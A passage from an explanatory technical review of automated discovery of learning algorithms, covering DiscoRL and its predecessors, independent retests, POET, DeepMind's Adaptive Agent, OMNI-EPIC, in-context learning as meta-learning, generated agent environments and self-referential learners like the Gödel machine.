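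The largest gain in these tests came from reformulating a problem. On one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, both the simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482 on the same budget. A language model could in principle propose such a reformulation, but in current systems people usually write the problem and keep it fixed during the search.

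## DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule learned from experience

A reinforcement learning rule may need to combine a long sequence of rewards, actions and predictions, which suits a trained network better than a short formula. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in *Nature*, took this approach furthest. Its system, DiscoRL, learned a rule from the experience of many agents playing video games. On the Atari benchmark, new agents trained with that rule beat agents trained with published hand-designed rules.

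### Returns, values and bootstrapping

A reinforcement learning agent has a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Its goal is a high return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and at 0.995 about 61%.

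Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so most agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return from each state. Bootstrapping means improving an earlier estimate with a later one. Suppose an agent values its current state at 5, then moves, receives a reward of 1 and values the new state at 6. With γ = 0.9, the target for the old state is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The estimate of 5 was too low by 1.4, so the move turned out better than expected. An actor-critic method uses this difference to make the move more likely in future, without waiting for the end of the game.

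People designed all of this, including the idea of predicting returns. Between 2018 and 2025, a changing group of DeepMind researchers that always included David Silver and Hado van Hasselt automated more and more of this design with an outer loop.

### From two numbers to a whole rule

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, started with just γ and λ, a number that controls how soon the agent falls back on its own estimates. The agent updates its weights on one stretch of experience, and the outer loop measures the new weights θ′ on the next stretch. Since the update is differentiable, the chain rule gives the effect of the meta-parameters φ on the measured performance J′:

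$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\phi}$$

This is called a meta-gradient. In the Atari experiments, it covered only the most recent update, which reduced the computation needed. The outer loop ran while a single agent trained, so there was no separate meta-training.

On 57 Atari games started from positions that human players had reached, the ordinary agent scored a median of 144.4%, where 100% is human level. Changing γ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the median to 211.9%, and letting the outer loop adjust both numbers raised it to 292.9%. With the games' usual starts, the hand-tuned agent scored 257.1% and the agent tuned by the outer loop scored 287.6%, so tuning γ by hand gave much of the improvement.

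Two years later, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) replaced the formula for the target with a network in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*. They tested it on Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling pellet. The inner loop got only three steps of experience at a time, too few for perfect play without bootstrapping. The network learned to bootstrap, and the agent learned to play perfectly. On Atari, the method eventually passed the median score of a strong actor-critic agent, helped by a hand-written heuristic that kept its predictions consistent.

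The agent in that system still predicted a value, because people had told it to. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removed that too. In their Learned Policy Gradient, or LPG, the agent outputs a policy and a vector y of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. An LSTM runs backwards over the agent's experience and produces two things for each step: a number π̂, which says how much to raise or lower the probability of the action taken, and a target ŷ for the vector. The agent's weights then change by

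$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat{\pi}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and α_y sets the weight of the second term. At first y is meaningless and doesn't affect what the agent does. The outer loop has to simultaneously find something worth predicting and a way to use the prediction. Meta-training was unstable without several extra penalty terms and a procedure for choosing each environment's step size.

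LPG learned from 15 toy environments, most of them small enough for the agent to be a lookup table. Oh and colleagues found that they could reconstruct the true values at several discount factors from the 30 numbers, but not from an ordinary value function. LPG beat A2C, a standard actor-critic method, in most of the training environments. Its outer loop used a policy gradient, so a search using that kind of rule had produced a better one, at least on those tasks. On Atari, which was not part of meta-training, LPG's agents beat human scores on 14 games but were behind A2C overall.

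### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL keeps LPG's basic design but gives the agent more outputs:

| Output | Content | Who decides its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| π(s) | probability of each action | people |
| y(s) | prediction about the state | the outer loop |
| z(s, a) | prediction about the state and an action | the outer loop |
| q(s, a) | expected return after an action | people |
| p(s, a) | the agent's own policy after an action | people |

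The rule itself is a meta-network with weights φ, which start out random. Discovery repeats the following steps:

1. Each of many agents plays its own game for a short stretch.
2. The meta-network runs backwards over that stretch. From the rewards, the ends of episodes and the agent's outputs, it calculates targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ.
3. The agent changes its weights θ to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
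4. The outer loop measures how well the agents now play, and passes gradients back through 20 agent updates to find out how φ should change.

In step 3, the agent minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat{\pi},\pi_\theta) + D(\hat{y},y_\theta) + D(\hat{z},z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}\big]$$

where D is again a divergence between distributions and L_aux trains q and p towards hand-designed targets. For step 4, the outer loop uses the same chain rule as the 2018 system, averaged over all the agents.

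Twenty updates are a very small part of an agent's training, so DiscoRL risks the same bias towards quick gains that affects learned optimizers. The meta-network also contains a slower LSTM, which takes in averages over each batch of experience and keeps a memory throughout an agent's training. This lets the rule behave differently early in an agent's training than late in it. During discovery, agents restarted with new weights after 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule had to work at every stage of training.

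The meta-network takes in the agent's outputs, not the game's images, so the same rule can train agents with different observations, actions and network designs. The meta-network is also small. Disco103, the version DeepMind released, has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-torch*, a community PyTorch port on PyPI.

### Results on old and new games

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They discovered another, Disco103, on those games plus the 16 games of ProcGen, which generates its levels at random, and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30.

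Disco57's main result is an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari. This measure discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is human level, so in the middle half of results, agents outscored random play by almost 14 times as much as people do. Disco57 beat every published hand-designed rule in the comparison, including MuZero, DeepMind's planning system, and needed less running time than MuZero. But the rule had been fitted to exactly these games, so the Atari score is weak evidence of meta-generalization, even though the agents were new.

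Other benchmarks test that better:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | used in discovery; 13.86 | used in discovery; about the same |
| ProcGen | new; beat published methods | used in discovery; better |
| DMLab-30 | new | used in discovery; better |
| Crafter (a survival game) | new; competitive | new; human level |
| NetHack (a dungeon game) | new; third on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | new; better |
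| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | new | new; better, and close to MuZero |

The ProcGen result is the most impressive, because Disco57 beat methods that people had developed with such benchmarks in mind. The NetHack agent also used none of the hand-made subtasks or extra rewards that such games often require. Disco103's lead on ProcGen and DMLab-30 is less informative, because it was trained on those benchmarks. Its lead on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban is evidence that a wider range of games produces a more general rule, although discovering Disco103 also took nearly twice as much computing time.

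Oh and colleagues ran an ablation, changing one part of the system and rerunning it. They replaced the 57 Atari games with 57 grid worlds, which changed the kind of task but not the number of tasks. The rule discovered this way did much worse on Atari, which helps explain why LPG had fallen short of A2C there.

In other ablations, discovery worked much worse without the hand-designed value function q, and also worse without the free predictions y and z. LPG's main claimed advantage was that it needed no value function, yet DiscoRL, the stronger system, uses one.

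The free predictions differ from values. They often spike before important events such as large rewards, and they carry information about how uncertain the agent's policy will be later on. They also depend on different parts of the image than the policy and the value do. Altering the agent's later predictions changes its current targets, so the rule has learned a form of bootstrapping. Nobody fully understands what each of the predicted numbers means, which is a disadvantage compared with a rule like Lion that fits on one line.

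### What it cost and what people still designed

Discovering Disco57 took 1,024 TPUv3 cores 64 hours, and Disco103 took 2,048 cores 60 hours. Even if each core counts as a whole TPU, the Disco103 run used about 4% of VeLO's total TPU time.

Oh and colleagues report that the best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or three agent lifetimes of 200 million steps. A researcher who tried three ideas on the whole benchmark would use as much experience. Over 57 games, that is 34.2 billion steps, or 171 full training runs. If the rule halved the experience an agent needs, it would save that much after 342 runs. The comparison makes discovery look somewhat more efficient than it was, because passing gradients back through 20 updates takes a lot of extra computation and memory, and the step count excludes failed attempts and the years spent on LPG and its predecessors.

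People still chose the games, the agent's architecture and the form of the rule, in which a network sets targets and the agent updates its outputs towards them. They also supplied the value function and its training method. The outer loop used an ordinary actor-critic method to evaluate the agents' play, and Adam to update the meta-network.

Whether improvements compound depends most on the outer loop's own method. Improving φ from agents' rewards is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so a better reinforcement learning rule could in principle be used to do it. LPG's success against A2C on its training tasks makes this somewhat more plausible. But the outer loop has to adjust hundreds of thousands of meta-parameters from noisy gradients, which is very different from playing Atari. Disco57 also did not help to discover Disco103, which was better because it had more games and more computing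 time.

### Independent tests

DeepMind released its code and the weights of Disco103, and several researchers have since tested them, mostly starting from the finished rule. In *GREMLIN*, independent researcher Gaspard (2026) instead reran the discovery procedure from random weights. Gaspard replaced the human-designed games with 16 new ones in which random neural networks determine what happens and what earns a reward. The rerun took 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of the 34.2 billion used to discover Disco57.

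The resulting rule improved on its untrained starting point in all 16 games and in four more that it had not practised on. It also did so on six human-designed tasks. These are the average scores on the six tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
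| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

DQN, a much older hand-designed method, beat Disco103 on four of the six games, and on Breakout Disco103 was barely better than a random rule. This does not refute the *Nature* results, because Gaspard used small networks that took in the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images, and trained them for 4 million steps. Only five agents per method played each game, and their scores varied a lot. But someone with a small problem and a modest budget can't assume that Disco103 will beat a standard method, even on a game used to discover it.

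Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied how Disco103 works internally, using a port checked against the original code. One experiment tested the rule's long-term memory by resetting it to zero after every update. Agents with the memory intact learned Catch well when every reward was multiplied by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000, but with the resets they did so only for factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory seems to help the rule work with very small rewards, at least in this simple game.

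Luo also reversed the controls of Catch partway through training. When both methods could store the same amount of past experience, DQN outperformed Disco103 by 0.090 in average normalised performance after the switch. Disco103 had led by 0.516 when the amounts differed, but that lead came from how quickly old experience was replaced, an effect that comparisons of whole systems can easily miss. In an exploration test where the reward lies at the end of a long chain of correct moves, Disco103 reached the same maximum depth as A2C and DQN.

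All of Disco103's training games had a single learning agent. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used it to train agents alongside partners that were also learning, and compared it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their usual partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, partly because they got in their partners' way less.

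The results were worse in a short navigation task. Disco103's teams improved by 1.066 points, but its agents scored 0.119 points lower than before training when Luo and Li paired them with their partners' original, untrained versions. The gain must have come from the partners or from habits that worked only within the pair. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) meta-learns a rule specifically for repeated games with an opponent, using only the agent's own experience and the payoff table.

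### Learned rules for training language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models, so a better rule could be very useful. Developers mostly use hand-designed methods such as PPO and GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. None of these follow-up studies uses Disco103 to train a large language model.

The nearest attempt is a demonstration in the PyPI documentation for disco-torch, which uses Disco103 to train a transformer with about 141,000 parameters to write increasing sequences of eight digits. The reported success rate is 86%, but this may refer to steps rather than whole sequences, because six of the seven steps (86%) in the sample output, 0 1 5 6 5 7 8 9, go up. Either way, the task is far too simple to show that the rule would help train a useful language model.

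Applying DiscoRL directly to a large language model would also be awkward, because its agents make a separate prediction z for every possible action. In Disco103, each of these predictions has 600 numbers. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens would need 60 million numbers for z alone, at every token. Researchers would have to redesign that part of the agent and probably repeat the discovery with language tasks.

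Researchers have so far tended to look for better rules for language models by modifying existing ones. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) uses evolution strategies to learn one component of GRPO, the measure of how far an update has moved the model, and compares the result with a randomly initialised version. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) searches more widely, using language-model agents to propose changes to the loss, the way the algorithm judges whether an answer was better than expected, and the penalties that keep training stable.

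## Generated tasks, broad data and learners that adapt in context

Disco103's rule seems to have become more general because it was learned from more kinds of games, but people had designed all of those games. An outer loop could also generate the tasks, which is Clune's third pillar. Some researchers have done this with programs that generate obstacle courses or simulated worlds. Developers of language models got a wide variety of tasks more easily, from text that people had already written.

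### POET's obstacle courses

Clune's group did its early work on this pillar with a simulated two-dimensional robot that walks on two legs. A small neural network controls its hips and knees. The robot gains points by moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and it solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that creates the courses while it trains the networks. A few numbers describe each course, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground.

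POET keeps a list of courses, each with its own network. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats these steps:

1. It picks courses on which the network already scores at least 200, and mutates them, for example by making the stumps slightly higher.
2. It discards a new course if the network it starts with scores below 50 on it (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to the most unusual.
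3. It trains every network a little further on its own course, using an evolution strategy.
4. It regularly tries each network on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the network already there, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

When there are more than 20 courses, POET removes the oldest.

Wang and colleagues then trained new networks directly on some of the hardest courses that POET had solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below 230. The networks had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

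A simple curriculum did somewhat better. It started on flat ground and made the obstacles more like the target course's each time the network scored 200. This often worked on the easiest courses but failed on the harder ones. POET had an advantage because it could move networks between courses. In one run, a network on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. A copy of it on a course with small stumps eventually had to stand up to jump over them. POET copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349, while the crouching one reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned off these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

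The comparison favours POET because it used only courses that POET had already solved. Nobody can choose a particular course and expect POET to solve it. The simple curriculum also got only as much training as POET had used on the target course and its direct ancestors, although POET was training up to 20 networks at once. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

POET can also run out of challenges, since each obstacle has a maximum size. Clune later described its courses as a "small, hand-chosen distribution". *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, also says that the limited problem space and the lack of a general measure of progress held the original back. POET's networks also don't get better at learning. Each one specialises in its own course, and the evolution strategy that trains them never changes. Wang and colleagues suggested that systems like POET could supply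 the tasks for meta-learning, which would make the learners better at learning.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind has trained a meta-learner on generated tasks, though without using POET. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, a single network that plays in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the original XLand, in which a task consists of a game, a world to play it in and any other players. The 2023 version added rules about how objects interact. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come near each other. In some tasks these rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experimenting. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible, and DeepMind sampled a pool of 25 billion of them.

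During training, AdA gets one to six trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. Since AdA can also earn rewards in later trials, training favours weights that make it explore early and remember what it found. The inner loop takes place entirely in AdA's memory, so after training it can improve from one trial to the next on a new task while its weights stay fixed.

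On new tasks from the same distribution, AdA's score rose with extra trials in more than 80% of cases. DeepMind also wrote 30 tasks by hand and tested both people and AdA on them. Both improved at a similar rate, though the people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. In one task, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right combination, then repeated the solution more quickly in later trials.

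AdA learns new tasks this quickly only after training for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at 30 steps per second. It also failed at some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another. Such tool use is extremely rare in XLand. When trained with at most six trials, AdA stopped improving after about 13, but training with up to 24 trials and a longer memory allowed it to adapt for more than 30 minutes.

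### Automatic curricula

Most tasks in such a large pool are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. An automatic curriculum chooses or creates tasks to suit what the learner can currently do. POET's limits of 50 and 300 are a simple example. AdA's best curriculum uses regret, which for a task 𝒯 is

$$\text{regret}(\mathcal{T}) = R^{*}_{\mathcal{T}} - R_{\mathcal{T}}(\text{agent})$$

where R* is the best achievable score and R is the agent's own. An easy task has little regret because the agent already does nearly as well as possible. An impossible task has little regret too, because no agent could do better on it. High regret therefore picks out tasks on which the agent could still improve. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so DeepMind estimated regret from errors in the agent's predictions and trained AdA on the tasks with the highest estimates. This worked much better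 than picking tasks at random. The tasks also became more complex as AdA improved, although the curriculum did not aim for complexity.

A good curriculum still needs a large pool of tasks to choose from. DeepMind compared training on the 25 billion tasks with training on a pool of 200 million. At each network size, training on the larger pool led to better performance on new tasks. The difference was greater for the larger network, which seems to have overfitted to the smaller pool.

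DeepMind's experiments with distillation, in which a trained network guides a new one, also provide some evidence of compounding, because one round of training made the next more efficient. A transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch, but clearly did better when an already trained small network guided its first 4 billion steps. Guidance helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the comparison included the teacher's training. The benefit was largest the first time and diminished when DeepMind repeated the process.

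### OMNI-EPIC

XLand has a huge number of tasks, but they all take place in the same kind of world. Clune's idea of having language models pick interesting tasks and write the environments as code was meant to remove this restriction. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, put it into practice, building on an earlier system called *OMNI* (2023). The new system works as follows:

1. A language model receives descriptions of several similar tasks from an archive, including both solved and failed ones, and proposes a new task in words.
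2. A language model writes Python code that builds the world, moves its objects, gives the rewards and checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a simulated robot on the task, starting from a network that solved a similar one.
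5. If the robot succeeds, the task enters the archive as solved. If not, the language model revises the task, for example by making it easier, and after too many failures the task enters the archive as failed.

The robots' successes and failures both influenced the later tasks. After robots had crossed one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC created a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross it. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, OMNI-EPIC left the box out of the later platform tasks. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, robots solved 16 tasks and failed at six.

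A longer run produced 200 tasks, including tidying a construction site and kicking a ball past a moving goalkeeper. To save computing time, the researchers assumed that every task was solved and didn't train robots on any of them. The run shows that language models can invent varied tasks, but it doesn't show that robots can learn them. When robots did train, the success check agreed with the judgements of 50 people only 72.7% of the time. The measure of the system's progress also relied on a language model to judge how interesting the tasks were, so it is not independent of the method.

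Although code is flexible, the experiments used only one physics simulator and one simple robot with six possible actions. As in POET, each task had its own specialist network, and Faldor and colleagues provide no evidence that these networks generalize. Training a single learner with a memory on all the tasks, as DeepMind did in XLand, would better test whether such varied tasks produce a good learner.

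### In-context learning in language models

Large language models also learn new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had to write tasks for them or divide their training into trials. If a prompt lists five made-up words with their plurals in an invented language, then a sixth word alone, a good model can often work out the sixth plural. Its weights don't change, and it loses what it learned when the prompt is gone.

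This ability comes from ordinary training on text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each token x_t from those before it. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{documents}}\left[\sum_{t} -\log p_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}\big)\right]$$

The formula closely resembles the objective of meta-learning. The weights θ correspond to the meta-parameters φ, each document is a task, and the earlier tokens are the experience the model can learn from. The loss on a late token measures how well the model predicts after reading everything before it. Training therefore favours weights that make good use of earlier text.

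A simple example shows how this can produce a learning algorithm. Suppose each document records the flips of a different coin, and the coins' chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that ignores the earlier flips can do no better than predict heads with probability ½, which gives a loss of 1 bit per flip. If there have been h heads in n flips, the best estimate for the next flip is

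$$p(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

With this formula, the expected loss falls to 0.92 bits after one flip and 0.78 after ten, and approaches 0.72 as the number of flips grows. Training to predict the next flip will therefore push a network towards this formula, or something close to it, without anyone programming it to estimate a coin's bias. But if every document recorded the same coin, the network could store that coin's bias in its weights, and learning from the earlier flips would not reduce its loss further. Chalmers's rules likewise needed several tasks before they learned from examples instead of building in a solution.

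### Is in-context learning meta-learning?

The main argument for calling it meta-learning is that a slow process has produced a fast one that learns. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) describes this as meta-learning reduced to ordinary supervised learning, in which the inner procedure is only implicit in the model's parameters. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the fast process may have a different learning rate, way of updating or built-in assumptions from the slow one. In the coin example, a single head moves the estimate from ½ to ⅔, a much bigger change than a typical step of gradient descent would make.

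In-context learning can also improve within a single prompt. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues gave a language model several related tasks in sequence, such as learning which of two options gives the higher reward. The earlier tasks temporarily changed the model's priors about later tasks and how it learned them. On a set of real-world prediction problems, the method was competitive with traditional learning algorithms.

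One argument against calling in-context learning meta-learning is that its inner loop has no explicit training procedure. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) contrasts it with methods in which an outer loop finds good starting weights and an inner loop adjusts them for each task. But this argument would also exclude AdA and other systems that learn through memory, which researchers generally count as meta-learners. *Agentic Large Language Models* accepts the label but calls in-context learning a "static" form, because the examples don't change the weights. It also treats the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples as guiding the outer loop, which reverses the usual description.

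A more serious objection is that nobody can easily tell whether a test task is new to a language model. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) argues that without precise definitions and measures, it is difficult to say how far the abilities of large general-purpose models are genuine meta-learning. Internet text isn't divided into tasks, so researchers can't simply hold some out for testing. *From Frege to chatGPT* also notes that a problem can look new within the prompt but be familiar from training. If a model translates a word into French after three examples, the examples may only have shown which of its existing skills to use.

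Even a genuine in-context learner may be limited to the kinds of task it was trained on. The coin formula learns only about coins whose flips are independent, so after six flips that alternate between heads and tails, it still gives heads a probability of ½, although a person would probably notice the pattern.

"Meta-learning" still seems a reasonable label for in-context learning, as long as it doesn't imply that the model can learn any task. Training on many documents improves how the model learns from the next one, which fits the definition. In-context learning also has a practical advantage over learned optimizers such as VeLO. Developers would train language models on text anyway, so the ability to learn in context adds little or nothing to the cost of training.

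### Generated environments for language-model agents

Text contains many descriptions of how to do things, but it gives a model no practice in acting and dealing with the consequences. Developers now generate environments to provide that practice, often with the help of other language models. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such systems. InfiniteWeb generates working websites, along with tasks and programs that score the results. AutoWebWorld represents a website as a fixed set of states and the possible moves between them, so a program can list and check possible routes through the site.

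*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 software tools. An AI agent searches the web for real data on a topic and turns it into a database, then a coding agent writes and tests tools for using the database. Language models also write the tasks and ways to check the answers. A task stays in the collection only if a test agent solves it in at least two of five attempts.

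The difficulty of the tasks matters because of how these models learn. Agent-World uses GRPO, which makes eight attempts at each task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, they all equal the average and there is nothing to reinforce. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

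This is about 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1 and 8% when it is 0.01. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), in which a language model redesigns the environment for its own training, likewise warns that very hard environments can remove the learning signal and that the model soon stops learning from very easy ones.

Dong and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The model's score rose from 32.4% to 65.4% on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service, and from 41.0% to 55.8% on BFCL V4, which tests the use of software tools. On MCP-Mark, which includes work in programs such as GitHub and Notion, it rose from 3.4% to 13.3%. But before reinforcement learning began, the model had trained on 40,000 examples produced by a ByteDance model. Some of the gain may come from imitating those examples rather than from practice in the environments.

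Scores also rose with the number of environments. The smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 18.4% on four groups of tasks with no environments and 38.5% with all 1,978. The first figure is the original model's score, so this comparison has the same problem with imitation. The large improvements between 10 and 500 environments are better evidence. Beyond 500, extra environments helped less and less.

Generated environments are not always better than existing ones. *EnvHarness* (2026) compares several sources of practice for a language model that keeps written notes on useful skills while its weights stay the same. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the model scored 50.37 with generated environments and 52.13 with the same number of environments from an existing benchmark. Environments aimed at the limits of what the model could do worked better than either. Training on one kind of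 generated task can also make a model worse at other tasks. In Agent-World's tests, a model trained with a rival system, EnvScaler, did worse on some software tasks than the Qwen3-8B model it was based on. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also warns that generated environments are often too tidy to prepare agents for the faults they will meet in real use.

Agent-World includes a more direct test of compounding. After the initial training, Dong and colleagues tested the model on new tasks, had another AI agent diagnose its failures, generated tasks to address them and trained the model again. They did this twice, both with their own model and with EnvScaler's:

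| Model and benchmark | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World-14B, τ²-Bench | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| Agent-World-14B, BFCL V4 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| Agent-World-14B, MCP-Mark (databases) | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| EnvScaler-8B, τ²-Bench | 37.9 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| EnvScaler-8B, BFCL V4 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| EnvScaler-8B, MCP-Mark (databases) | 9.5 | 13.9 | 15.1 |

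The second round added less than the first in all six cases, between about a quarter and three-fifths as much. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and a percentage point may be harder to gain at a higher score. There was also little reason to expect the gains to compound, because a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, found the improving model's weaknesses and wrote the new tasks in every round, and GPT-OSS-120B did not improve. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical of systems in which tasks and agents change together. People still design the process that changes the tasks and agents, and the system cannot revise it.

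## Self-referential learners and higher meta-levels

In each machine system described so far, people designed the top level, such as Adam in DiscoRL, and it stays the same however much the levels below it improve. A level 2 could improve level 1, which improves the learner, but level 2 would then need improving too, and so would every level added above it. Designers can escape this infinite regress by accepting a fixed process at some level, or they can try to build a self-referential learner, which can change its own improvement procedure.

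### From the 1987 thesis to the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, was an early attempt to build such a learner. Schmidhuber (2017) described the thesis as genetic programming applied to itself. Genetic programming breeds computer programs by mutating and recombining them. The mutation procedure is also a program, so the same method could in principle breed a better one, then a better way of breeding mutation procedures, and so on. Schmidhuber also wrote a small language that could extend itself, but conceded that the results showed no concrete case of self-reference.

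A system that can change anything about itself can also ruin itself, so it needs some way of telling good changes from bad ones. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest possible test, which is mathematical proof. A Gödel machine starts with ordinary problem-solving software, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its starting software, its goal and whatever its designers know about the environment. The machine improves itself as follows:

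1. The proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs from the axioms.
2. It looks for a proof that one particular rewrite of the machine's software is worth making now, where u is the expected future reward:

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

3. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

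The option to keep searching includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a machine with sound axioms never accepts a rewrite when waiting would have been better. The proof that a rewrite is good must also account for its effects on every later rewrite, so Schmidhuber concludes that all the meta-levels collapse into one.

However, some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Other rewrites can be proved useful, but the machine would never find the proof in time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 20 instructions to choose from, a program of 30 instructions gets about one step in 10³⁹. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second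 would take about 30 trillion years to reach that program's first step. The machine may switch to a faster searcher, but only after the slow one has proved that it should switch.

Most improvements in machine learning don't come with proofs. Nobody has proved that Muon will train a particular language model better than Adam, so researchers run both and compare them. Schmidhuber argues that people can't do much without a proof either, but they adopt unproved improvements all the time, and some turn out to be very useful. A Gödel machine could reason about probabilities, but somebody would first have to write axioms that link, say, a test on small models to results on large ones. It is much easier to prove that a rewrite does the same calculation in half the time, so a real Gödel machine might mostly find improvements of that kind.

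Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm relied on measured reward rather than proof. It let a learner modify itself, then undid the modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Language-model agents that edit their own code also test their changes.

### Networks that change their own weights

Another approach is to give a neural network control over all its own weights. Schmidhuber's 1993 paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* gave every connection in a network an address. The network could read a weight by outputting its address, or change it by outputting its address and a number. It could change any weight this way, including those that produced the addresses. Gradient descent still had to find good starting weights, and the method stored a number for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would have needed a trillion stored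 numbers. Schmidhuber presented the design only to show that such networks were possible.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, found a much more practical way for a matrix W to change itself. Leaving out a normalising function, each step is

$$(y_t, k_t, q_t, \beta_t) = W_{t-1}x_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(W_{t-1}q_t - W_{t-1}k_t\big)\otimes k_t$$

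The matrix W takes the input x and produces an answer y and instructions for changing itself. The vector k selects what to change, Wk is its current value and Wq is the new value. The number σ(β), between 0 and 1, sets the step size. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, giving a change for each weight. This is essentially the delta rule that Chalmers's search rediscovered, except that the matrix generates its own inputs and targets. Every change to W also affects the instructions that W produces next.

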